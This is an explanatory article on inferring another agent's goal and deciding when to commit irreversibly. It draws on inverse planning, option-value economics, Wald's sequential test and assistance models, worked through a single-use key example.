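# Acting irreversibly on another agent's inferred goal: when to commit and when to wait

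## What is the choice, and how does an observer infer a goal?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists build programs that do it for robots, software assistants and security systems. Most of that work ends once the program has identified the goal. The problem changes when the observer can also act on the inference and cannot undo the action. A helper that acts early may commit permanently to the wrong goal, but if it waits until it is certain, it may be too late to help.

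The observer watches a person or machine, called the observed agent, infers its high-level goal, and decides whether to commit. The high-level goal is what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, as opposed to the step it is taking now. The observer's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible goals, given the evidence so far. To commit is to take an irreversible action that serves one candidate goal.

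### The single-use key

In a simple example of this choice, a person is heading for one of two locked rooms, A or B, which are equally likely at first. The observer has a key that can open either door but breaks after one use. The observer gains 10 points for opening the right door, loses 20 for opening the wrong one, and gets 0 for never using the key. The observer also loses 1 point for each step spent watching. At each step, the person moves towards the true goal with probability 0.75 and towards the other room with probability 0.25.

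Using the key immediately has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing, so the observer has a reason to watch. The best moment to use the key depends on the value of watching further, which depends on how much each step reveals about the agent's goal.

### From actions back to goals

Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Bayesian inverse planning runs the other way: a goal is probable to the extent that the observed actions would be sensible ones for somebody who had it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people read each other, and applied Bayes' rule to a model of a planner. If each action depends only on the current situation and the goal, the rule takes a simple form:

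P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Π P(action | state, g)

Here P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal g before any evidence. The symbol Π means that the probabilities of each observed action, given an agent with goal g, are multiplied together. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the person's first step is towards A. The score for A is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the score for B is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the probability of A is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. After a second step towards A, the scores are 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for A and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9. Each step towards A triples the odds of A, and each step towards B divides them by three.

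| Steps seen so far | Odds, A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| One towards A | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Two towards A | 9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Three towards A | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Two towards A, one towards B | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

The observer's inference depends only on how many more steps the agent has taken in one direction than in the other. After one step each way, the observer is as uncertain about the goal as it was at the start, and it has lost 2 by waiting.

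The figure of 0.75 stands in for a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(action | state, g) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(each available action))

Q(action) is how good the action is for an agent with goal g, often the negative of the remaining distance. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its goal, while at a very high β it almost never errs, and one step can be enough to identify the goal. In the key example, a step the right way leaves the person two steps nearer the goal than a step the wrong way would, so odds of three to one correspond to exp(2β) = 3, or a β of about 0.55. An observer who assumed twice that value would treat each step as nine-to-one evidence, and its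 probability for the goal would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after a single step. How fast the observer becomes confident therefore depends partly on the β it assumes, and a wrong assumption makes that confidence unjustified.

The other ingredients can also vary. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) presents a system that infers goals from verbal descriptions, combining the Boltzmann model with a prior that favours goals the agent can reach easily. The Boltzmann model accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) replaces it with a planner that looks only a limited way ahead, acts, and plans again. Under that model, an observer can still learn about a person's goal from their actions when they walk into a dead end or permanently ruin their chances of success.

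Body movements are also evidence of a goal. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) kept the exponential rule but defined a plan's cost as the kinetic energy of its movements. They used a physics simulation to work out what falls and what stays put. On block-building and obstacle-course tasks, their model matched people's judgements more closely than simple geometric rules, a standard robotics planner without the physics, or OpenAI's ChatGPT v5.0.

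Baker and colleagues had tested the original idea on a much simpler task. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze containing three marked goals, and rated at each pause how likely each goal was. A version of inverse planning in which the agent may occasionally change its goal correlated with their ratings at 0.97, against 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. A crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, so most of the mazes barely distinguished the theories. The mazes that did had a gap in the wall, and they showed that people took the whole path into account. When the dot went round the wall instead of taking a short cut through it to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well.

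The success of the changeable-goal version matters for anyone with a single-use key because an observer can infer the person's goal correctly, open door A, and then see the person switch to door B.

### Plan recognition as planning

Researchers in automated planning developed a similar method based on plan costs. For each candidate goal, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) compares the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal with the lowest cost of a plan that also contains the observed actions in order. The method keeps the goal if the two costs are equal and rejects it if including the observed actions raises the cost. In the paper's example, an agent starts in one room of a building and may be heading for any of three others. Its two observed moves lie on a best route to two of those rooms but on no best route to the third, so the method rejects the third.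 The method needs no library of past behaviour, only a description of the possible actions and their costs.

The test's weakness is that it assumes the agent never makes mistakes. In the key example, where the rooms are in opposite directions, the test would rule out B after a single step towards A. But the person in that example steps the wrong way a quarter of the time, so an observer who used the key on that basis would open the wrong door one time in four.

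The following year Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned the test into a matter of degree. For each goal G and set of observations O they compute

Δ = (cost of the best plan for G that fits O) − (cost of the best plan for G that does not fit O)

and set the odds of seeing O, for an agent with goal G, at exp(−βΔ). In one of their examples an agent wanders across a grid by a route that is not the shortest to anywhere, so the older test would reject every goal, the true one included. After six moves Δ is about 3.17 for one goal and 0.83 for another. With β at 1 and equal priors, the second goal comes out roughly seven and a half times as probable as the first, and both stay in play.

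Comparing plans that fit the observations with plans that do not helps the newer formula distinguish between goals. Suppose an agent can move only up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. One goal lies directly above it, and another lies above and to the left. Moving up begins a shortest plan for both, so the older test cannot separate them. But a shortest plan for the left-hand goal could also have begun with a move left, while every shortest plan for the goal directly above begins with a move up. The move up is therefore better evidence for the goal directly above, and the newer formula reflects this.

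### Why the high-level goal stays uncertain

If a shared corridor leads to the two rooms, every step along it is as likely for a person going to A as for one going to B, so each factor in the product is the same for both goals and the posterior stays at 0.5. The observer can predict the next step almost perfectly without learning which room the person is going to. Waiting through ten such steps would reduce the payoff by 10, the full value of opening the right door. Participants in the maze study also gave A and B similar probabilities for as long as one path was the shortest to both, and settled on a goal when the dot had passed the wall and turned.

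High-level goals are usually in this position, because many of them share their first steps. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, measured the effect with a model in which goals break down into tasks and tasks into single actions. In one of their test domains, a cook can make 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. Every meal has one main dish, with or without a starter and a dessert, so 1,080 meals are possible. Even if an observer knew for certain which main dish the cook was making, 36 meals would still be possible.

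With the first 20% of the cook's actions visible, the program's top guess was right 10.5% of the time, rising to 44.0% at 40% of the plan, 75.5% at 60% and 80.3% at 80%. Some of the early failure came from the program considering only five candidate meals at a time; at the 20% mark, the true meal was among the five in just 22.3% of cases. But the slow start was mainly due to different meals sharing their early steps. On the Monroe benchmark, a standard test set where most goals can be distinguished after a few actions, the same program had the true goal among its top three in 90% of cases at 20% of the plan and in every case at 30%. An observer with a list of plausible goals can often work out beforehand where their plans diverge, and so how long it will have to watch before it can tell them apart.

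Language models can rule out candidate goals faster than the evidence justifies, which is dangerous when the observer can act only once. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models planning problems with lists of candidate goals and asked for the most likely ones, with ties allowed. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, named 4.6 goals on average when it had 10% of the actions, and the true goal was among them 47.3% of the time. With 30% of the actions, it named only 2.0 goals on average, and its hit rate fell to 37.1%. Given the whole plan, it reached 78.5%, against 98.8% for a conventional method that counts how many of a goal's unavoidable steps have already occurred. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, reached 96.9%, so not all language models share this weakness.

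When actions don't show which goal a person has, other cues might. Someone who pauses at a junction may be working out a hard route, which would suggest that their goal is the harder one to reach. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested how much people rely on such cues, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a maze. They analysed 95 participants' judgements of which of two positions a player was pushing a box towards.

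Actions changed these judgements most. On maps where one position was reachable and the other was not, people began with a mild preference for the reachable one, at 0.56. A single informative move raised that to 0.81 or lowered it to 0.24, depending on its direction. The move changed the odds by a factor of between three and four, close to the factor of three in the key example. Pauses had less effect. On maps with one easy and one hard goal, confidence in the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 if the player moved quickly and to 0.75 if the player paused first. Whether a goal was achievable mattered mainly before the player had moved. While the person is still in the shared corridor, an observer can expect to learn something from their hesitations, but much less than from the turn at the end.

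### Irreversibility and what it destroys

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. For an outcome that could be reached before an action, the action's irreversibility is the increase in the least effort needed to reach that outcome. The increase is zero if the action made the outcome no harder to reach, and infinite if the outcome can no longer be reached.

The degree of irreversibility can decide whether to act. Suppose the observer could fetch a spare key for 12, and the lost key were the only harm from a wrong guess. A wrong guess would then end at 10 − 12 = −2 instead of −20. Using the key at once would have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 instead of −5, so the same guess would be a good one on the same evidence.

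Because the measure refers to an outcome, the same action can be harmless for one goal and ruinous for another. Opening door A does no harm to a person who wants A but rules out the goal of a person who wants B, so the observer needs its posterior over goals to judge how serious the action is. Waiting can also rule out outcomes, because a person who finds the door locked may go home, and unlocking it later won't help them. The penalty of 1 per step is a crude approximation of that loss.

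A decision rule can also make a reversible choice final. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, studied helpers that fetch keys and open doors for another agent on a grid. The helpers could put a key down again, but the baseline helper committed to a goal as soon as its probability was 0.05 above an even split, and never reconsidered. With two candidate goals, that meant acting at 0.55, and the helper saved the other agent 14.5 steps on average, about the same as the 14.4 saved by a helper that kept revising its beliefs. With six goals, it meant acting at about 0.22, and the baseline saved 10.5 steps against 11.6. Commitment was not the only difference between the two helpers, since the baseline also treated all goals as equally likely until it committed. But Shen and colleagues attribute its errors to premature commitment, because the other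 agent often has to pass close to a false goal on the way to the true one.

An irreversible action can block the observed agent's goal, as when the key breaks in the wrong door. It can also interfere with the observer's own task, meaning whatever job it has apart from helping. For example, a delivery robot that uses its only key on a stranger's door may have needed that key to deliver its parcel. Shen and colleagues leave this second loss out of their calculation, which doesn't count a helper's effort against helping, and name it as future work. Watching the person for longer makes the robot less likely to choose the wrong door, but it doesn't reduce the second loss, because the robot uses up its key even when it opens the right door.

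## What is waiting worth when an action cannot be undone?

After one step towards A, the observer with the single-use key puts the probability of A at 0.75, so opening door A has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the observer should use the key. But it can keep watching and decide later, which is worth 4.8. The difference of 2.3 is option value, the extra value of delaying a choice because later information may change it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about land, and statisticians had solved a closely related problem in the 1940s.

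### Land that can be developed only once

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental damage lowers its net benefits in some important cases, so an efficient policy would restrict the project to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

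Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out in full the simplest version of the argument, which has two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, develop it later or leave it alone, and development is permanent. Future conditions, θ, are unknown until the start of the second period. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods, 1 stands for developed land and 0 for undeveloped land, and E is the average over the possible values of θ.

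Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The maximum is inside the average because a planner who waits will choose after learning θ. A planner who forgets about learning would put it outside, and value waiting at

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Fisher says that generations of cost–benefit analysts, including himself, have done the calculation this way. The option value is the difference between the two figures for waiting, E[max] − max E. It is never negative, because the best choice for each value of θ is at least as good as any single choice for all values.

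Suppose the observer with the key could watch only one step. Whichever way the person moved, the observer would then assign a probability of 0.75 to one of the doors, and opening that door would score 2.5 on average. Without seeing the step, its best option is to leave the key unused, which scores 0. The option value is therefore 2.5, and since watching the step subtracts 1 from the score, waiting is worth 1.5. This calculation uses only the average score, so waiting is worthwhile even for an observer that is not averse to risk.

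### Why free information never lowers expected value

The statistician I. J. Good proved the same inequality in 1967, in a note on why people should use all available evidence. An agent can either choose among several acts now or first see the result of a free experiment. U(act, g) is the value of an act if the goal is g.

Choose now: max over acts of Σ P(g) × U(act, g)

Look first: Σ P(result) × [max over acts of Σ P(g | result) × U(act, g)]

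An agent that looks first can still ignore the result and take the act it would have chosen anyway, which has the same expected value as choosing now. Picking the best act for each result therefore does at least as well as choosing now, and it does better exactly when some possible result would make a different act better.

The proof assumes that the experiment uses no time or other resources, that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and that all the acts are still available afterwards on the same terms. The first and last assumptions often fail when an observer watches another agent, because watching takes time and the other agent may not wait. Irreversible action also violates the last assumption, because once the observer has used the key, it has no choice left to improve, and even evidence about the person's goal that takes no resources to gather cannot help it.

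### A profitable investment that should wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher restates their example, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever but can never recover the cost of building it. Say the factory costs 1,000 and a widget now sells for 100. Next period the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts the future at 10% per period.

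The average future price is 100, so the factory's expected revenue is worth 100 + 100/0.1 = 1,100, and building now yields an expected profit of 100. If the firm waits one period and the price rises, the factory is worth 150 + 150/0.1 = 1,650, for a profit of 650. If the price falls, the factory is worth only 550, so the firm doesn't build it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 650/1.1, or about 295. Building now is profitable, but it is worth about 195 less than waiting.

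With these figures, the factory breaks even at a starting price of about 91. But if the price will rise or fall by half next period, the firm should wait unless the price starts above about 156. The price at which building at once is the best choice can therefore be much higher than the price at which it is profitable.

Whether the firm should wait depends on how far the price might fall, because waiting lets it avoid building the factory in that case. How far the price might rise doesn't affect the decision, because the firm would then end up with the factory either way. Economists call this the bad-news principle. It also applies to the key. If the agent's next step agrees with the observer's current guess, the observer opens the same door it would have opened without waiting, so watching another step is useful only if that step might disagree with the guess.

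*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the general rule that a project is worth investing in now only if deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Fisher argued that the option values in the land and investment problems are formally equivalent, since each is the difference between an average of maximums and a maximum of averages. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished the environmental version, which measures what learning is worth to somebody who has decided to wait, from Dixit and Pindyck's, which measures the net value of waiting. For the key, with one step to watch, these values are 2.5 and 1.5 respectively, and an observer deciding whether to wait needs the net value.

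### Wald's test and the origin of stopping thresholds

In the land and factory examples, all the uncertainty disappears on a known date. An observer watching somebody walk gets evidence a little at a time, and has to decide after every step whether it has seen enough. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, solved a problem of this kind during the Second World War, when the armed forces wanted to test munitions without using up more than necessary.

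Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that the person is going to A or to B. After each observation, the tester computes the ratio

L = P(all observations so far | A) / P(all observations so far | B)

and accepts A if L has reached (1 − β)/α, accepts B if L has fallen to β/(1 − α), and otherwise takes another observation. α is the tolerated chance of accepting A when B is true, and β the tolerated chance of accepting B when A is true. With both at 10%, the thresholds are 9 and 1/9. In the key example each step multiplies or divides L by three, so the tester stops when one door is two steps ahead.

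Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average. The saving comes from stopping early when the evidence is clear. An observer who always watched five steps and chose the door with the majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time. An observer who waits for a lead of two is wrong 10% of the time and watches 3.2 steps on average.

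Wald's thresholds depend on error rates that the tester chooses beforehand, whereas the observer with the key has to work out from the payoffs how much error to accept.

### Solving the single-use key

Opening the likelier door, when its probability is p, is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. This breaks even at p = 2/3. Let N be the lead the observer requires before it acts, meaning the number of steps towards one door minus the number towards the other. Since each step of lead triples the odds, the observer acts when

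p = 3^N / (3^N + 1)

The average wait follows from how fast the lead grows. Since three steps in four go the right way, the lead of the right door grows by 0.5 per step on average. When the observer stops, that lead is N with probability p and −N with probability 1 − p, which averages N(2p − 1). Dividing by 0.5 gives the expected number of steps:

2N(2p − 1) = 2N(3^N − 1) / (3^N + 1)

Each step costs 1, so the value of the policy is 30p − 20 minus this wait.

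| Lead required (N) | Probability of the right door | Value of opening it | Expected wait | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 8.93 | 5.57 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 9.63 | 7.80 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 9.88 | 9.92 | −0.04 |

The best policy is to wait for a lead of two and act at a probability of 0.9, well above the break-even point of 2/3. An observer that acted as soon as the expected value was positive would stop at a lead of one and earn 1.5, less than half as much. Henry described this error of choosing by averages and committing too soon. An overly cautious observer that waited for a lead of five would open the right door 99.6% of the time, but would do slightly worse than if it had never used the key.

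Regret is the observer's shortfall against a policy that knew the goal from the start and so scored 10 immediately. If the observer waits for a lead of two, its regret is 6.2, of which it loses 3.2 to time spent watching and an expected 3 to opening the wrong door. Waiting for a lead of three reduces the expected loss from errors to 1.07 but increases the loss from watching to 5.57.

The table covers only policies with a fixed lead. We can check that more complicated policies do no better by comparing acting now with watching one more step and then following the best policy.

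| Current lead | Value of acting now | Value of watching further |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.69 |
| 3 | 8.93 | 7.93 |

Watching is better than acting by 2.3 at a lead of one, but worse by 0.31 at a lead of two. At a lead of two, the next step has a 0.3 probability of going against the favoured door, which would return the lead to one and make the observer resume watching. That possibility is worth 0.69, less than the 1 lost by looking. At a lead of three, even a contrary step would leave a lead of two, and the observer would open the same door anyway, so watching that step gains nothing and still loses another 1. The observer should therefore never watch beyond a lead of two, and should never give up before reaching it, since watching always has a positive value until then.

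The observer also benefits from being able to decide as it goes. If it had to fix the number of steps in advance, its best plan would be to watch two steps, open the door if they agreed, and leave if they didn't. That plan is worth 2.375.

The 0.9 confidence level depends on these payoffs and this cost of watching, so it doesn't carry over to other problems. A lead of two is best when each step of watching costs between about 0.81 and 2.05. Below that range, the observer should wait for a lead of three or more. Between 2.05 and 2.5, a lead of one is enough, and above 2.5 the observer should leave the key alone.

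### Choosing between targets that take time to reach

The observer with the key can open a door as soon as it decides, but a robot or an animal usually has to travel first, and its movements while undecided affect what it can reach later. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, computed the best policies for such a case. In their model, a decision-maker stands on a line with a reward at each end. It knows the value of one reward and gets noisy measurements of the other at set times. The model penalizes delay and fast movement, and the decision-maker collects a reward only by going to its end of the line and stopping there.

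Delay was often the best policy, especially when the difference between the rewards was small relative to the noise and waiting carried little penalty. In one set of examples, the known reward was worth 1. When the second measurement raised the estimate of the other reward to 1.90, the decision-maker went straight to that reward without using the third measurement. When the estimate was 1.10, it waited for the third measurement, although it had time to reach the reward before then. When the estimate was 0.85, it drifted towards the known reward but put off the final decision. A decision-maker can therefore start moving towards the more likely option without giving up the other.

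Wang and colleagues also found a limit on how long information can justify waiting. If σ is the typical size of the measurement error, then after j measurements the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

This bound shrinks steadily as measurements accumulate. When waiting for the next measurement costs more than the greatest possible cost of travelling to a reward, no measurement after a certain point can be worth having. In their worked example, that point comes after the eighth measurement. The key example has no such limit, because whenever two steps cancel out, the next one is worth as much as the first was. Each pair cancels out with probability 0.375, so waits can be long, but fewer than 1% last beyond ten steps.

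A decision-maker's position can also affect how much it learns. When Wang and colleagues made measurements more accurate near the uncertain reward, the best policy was sometimes to move towards that reward even though the current estimate favoured the known one.

### Information has to arrive in time

Waiting is useful only if the evidence comes before the damage. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for robot planners in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*. They compared a fixed sequence of actions with a branching plan, whose later actions depend on what the robot sees. Branching improves the plan only if the robot can observe something that changes the best way to continue, and can do so before the irreversible outcome, after which every continuation fails equally.

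Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, a robot can reach its goal in 10 time steps by crossing ice, but half the time it falls through and loses the whole 50-step episode. Crossing takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, while a detour takes 20. Nothing shows that the ice is about to break, so the robot gains nothing by setting out and watching for danger, and it has to choose the detour at the start.

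In the other example, one of two doors is locked at random. Guessing takes 10 steps if the robot is right and 18 if it has to walk back to the other door, for an average of 14. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, so a robot that checks it always arrives in 12. For a planner restricted to one fixed sequence, checking only adds 2 steps, because the planner can't use what the switch shows.

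Chowdhury and colleagues tested both cases in simulation, using planners with a perfect model of their surroundings. On the locked-door task, branching raised the success rate from 59% to 87%. The branching planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, and the fixed-sequence planner never did. On the ice task, both planners always succeeded because both took the detour. With a model learned from data, branching raised the success rate on the locked-door task from 59% to only 71%, so a planner also needs to predict reasonably accurately what it will observe.

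The difference matters for an observer inferring a goal. If the two rooms lie in different directions, the person's steps reveal the goal while the key is still intact, as the switch does. But if the observer must use the key while the person is still in a shared corridor, the evidence comes too late, so the observer should decide at the start. With these payoffs, it should leave the key unused.

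Some evidence appears only after the observer has acted. A helper may be unable to find out whether someone wanted a door open until it opens the door and sees their reaction. In that case waiting brings no information, so the standard argument for delay doesn't apply.

### When more learning favours a bigger commitment

If better information will be available later, it seems natural to commit less now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proved this for all-or-nothing choices like the single-use key. Better information raises the value of waiting, because the decision-maker will choose better later, but it does not change the value of an action that leaves no later choice. So if waiting is best with a poor source of information, it is also best with a good one.

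The conclusion can fail when a commitment is a matter of degree, as many are. Let x be the size of the first commitment and J(x) the best expected result the decision-maker can get from its later choices, given what it believes by then. The slope of J is the value of committing slightly more. Under Epstein's theorem, better information lowers the best first commitment if this slope is a concave function of those beliefs, and raises it if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, the effect can go either way. Better information spreads the later beliefs more widely, towards certainty one way or the other, which lowers the average slope in the concave case and raises it in the convex case.

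Epstein applied the theorem to a planner who can pave any share of a piece of farmland but can never restore it. As expected, the more the planner will learn, the less it should pave now. But the effect of learning was ambiguous for a person deciding how much to save, even though money spent is gone for good, and for a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after learning the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning reduces the number of machines the firm should buy. If they can't, the prospect of learning can increase that number, because a firm with few machines couldn't take advantage of a high price.

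A small change to the key example has the same effect. Suppose the observer must buy the key for 2, with no refund, before the person sets off. If the observer could learn nothing about the goal, it would never use the key, so buying it would lose 2. If the observer can watch the person, the key is worth 3.8 and buying it gains 1.8. The prospect of learning makes the irreversible payment worthwhile because buying the key lets the observer decide later whether to use it.

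Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defended the original intuition by restating it. They asked whether better information moves the first choice closer to the option that leaves the most freedom later, whether or not that option is the smaller one. On this definition, buying the key is the flexible choice, and more learning favours it. They concluded that the effect also holds for Epstein's firm, and noted that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold even when the condition fails. However, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. It is safer for an observer to ask which choices an action leaves open, because irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait.

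### When waiting closes options

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, considered the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They argued that a hard-to-reverse step, such as allying the movement with a political party, is often worth postponing. But they noted that being able to reverse a decision has no value when people already know how good their options are or cannot learn more. The OECD's account of cost–benefit analysis likewise treats the chance of learning as a requirement for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Delay also has irreversible effects, and keeping options open matters less if the best opportunities are fleeting.

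Suppose the routes share a corridor, so the observer must watch k uninformative steps before they divide. Each of these steps lowers the value of the whole policy by 1, leaving 3.8 − k. With three steps the policy is worth 0.8, but with four it is worth −0.2, so the observer shouldn't start watching.

Aird's essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes a related objection to treating waiting as the safe default. Delaying an action often gradually reduces its benefits, and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. Aird argues that delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more beneficial. The harm from acting can also fade on its own, which makes some actions more reversible than they look.

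Suppose that in the key example, the person gives up and goes home with probability h after each step, so the observer misses the opportunity to act and is left with only the loss from watching. At h = 0.1, waiting for a lead of two is still best, though its value falls from 3.8 to 2.36. At h = 0.3, waiting for a lead of two is worth 0.54, while acting at a lead of one is worth 0.75. Above about h = 0.255, the observer should act at a lead of one, when the probability is 0.75, although this would be premature with a more patient person. Above h = 0.6, watching for even one step loses more value than it gains.

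Someone who keeps an irreversible option open must also avoid taking it by accident. Schubert and Garfinkel noted that a movement that repeatedly has the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step will almost certainly take it eventually, if the probability of doing so never falls below some minimum above zero. An observer with a 1% chance of using the key by mistake at each step has a 63% chance of using it within 100 steps.

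## When is it safe to act on the best guess at once?

The observer with the single-use key waits for a lead of two because opening the wrong door leaves it 30 points worse off than opening the right one. Suppose instead that the key survives a wrong opening. The observer sees its mistake immediately and can take the key back and open the other door for 2 points, so a wrong guess ends at 10 − 2 = 8. Acting at once then earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, while watching one step first earns an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 8.5. Watching lowers the chance of a wrong opening from 0.5 to 0.25, which saves 0.5 points on average but loses 1, so the observer should open a door before the person has moved.

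The price of a mistake is all that has changed. If c is how much worse a wrong opening ends than a right one, the formulas for the key give these best policies:

| Price of a wrong opening (c) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Open a door at once |
| 4 to 14.7 | Wait for a lead of one |
| 14.7 to 36.9 | Wait for a lead of two |

For the original key, c is 30. The key with a spare available for 12 falls in the middle row, where using it at once is worth 4 but watching one step first is worth 6.

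### Hidden goals and helper actions

An observer usually has more than two goals to consider and more than one chance to help. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described this situation as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of acting in steps, where the result of an action depends only on the current state and the action itself. The hidden-goal version has these parts:

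- a set of states and a finite set of possible goals, G
- the actions open to the agent, and those open to the observer, which usually include doing nothing
- the probability of each next state, given the current state, the action and the goal
- a reward for each action, which depends on the state and the goal
- the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each of its actions in a given state with a given goal
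- the probabilities of the starting states and of the goals

The agent has one goal, which doesn't change. The agent and the observer take turns acting, and the observer sees everything except the goal. The rewards measure what is good for the agent, and the observer tries to maximize their expected total. This is a special case of a POMDP, the standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden.

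In this general form, the observer's help can do harm, so acting on a best guess carries no guarantee. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, an earlier paper by Fern and Tadepalli, introduced a narrower model that does allow a guarantee. For each action the agent might take, the observer has a matching helper action. The reward is 1 if the agent's next action matches the help and 0 otherwise. The agent always takes the matching action if it is acceptable for its goal. Otherwise, it takes another acceptable action, as it would have without help.

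This model assumes that the agent is competent without help, so its actions are good evidence of its goal. It also assumes that the agent recognises and accepts useful help, and that wrong help leaves the agent no worse off.

Some real tasks come close, such as suggesting folders to a computer user, who can ignore a wrong suggestion. Fern and colleagues tested an assistant for this task on a simulated user, based on records of 810 requests to open or save files among 226 folders. The assistant revised its suggestions after every response. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 with an existing prediction program and 2.6 with the Windows default. Part of the gain came from considering every folder, including ones the user had never opened, and part from revising the suggestions.

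### Why the best guess makes few mistakes

In the helper-action model, an observer's regret is the number of its offers that the agent refuses, because an observer that knew the goal could always offer help that the agent would accept.

Fern and colleagues analysed a policy in which an observer considers only the next action. The observer keeps a list of the goals that the agent's behaviour has not ruled out, each with its prior probability. For each helper action, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals for which the agent would accept that action, then offers the action with the highest total. The observer ignores evidence that makes a goal less likely without ruling it out, and it never waits to learn more.

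Each refusal at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list. Call this total M, and suppose the agent refuses an offer. There are two cases:

- The goals that suited the offer made up at least half of M. The agent always accepts help that suits its goal, so the refusal rules them all out, and at most half of M remains.
- The goals that suited the offer made up less than half of M. The observer had picked the action with the highest total, so the action the agent took instead also suited goals worth less than half of M. Only those goals can stay on the list.

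M starts at 1, so after n refusals it is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g always stays on the list, so its prior probability cannot be more than M:

P(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, and therefore n ≤ log₂(1/P(g))

Averaging over the possible goals gives the bound:

expected refusals ≤ Σ P(g) × log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the agent refuses at most three offers, however long the task lasts.

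If some goals are more likely than others, the average falls. Suppose the eight goals have these probabilities:

| Prior probability of the goal | Number of such goals | Most refusals possible | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1/64 | 4 | 6 | 0.375 |

The entropy is 2 bits, so the agent refuses at most two offers on average. But an agent with one of the four rare goals may refuse six, twice the maximum when all the goals were equally likely.

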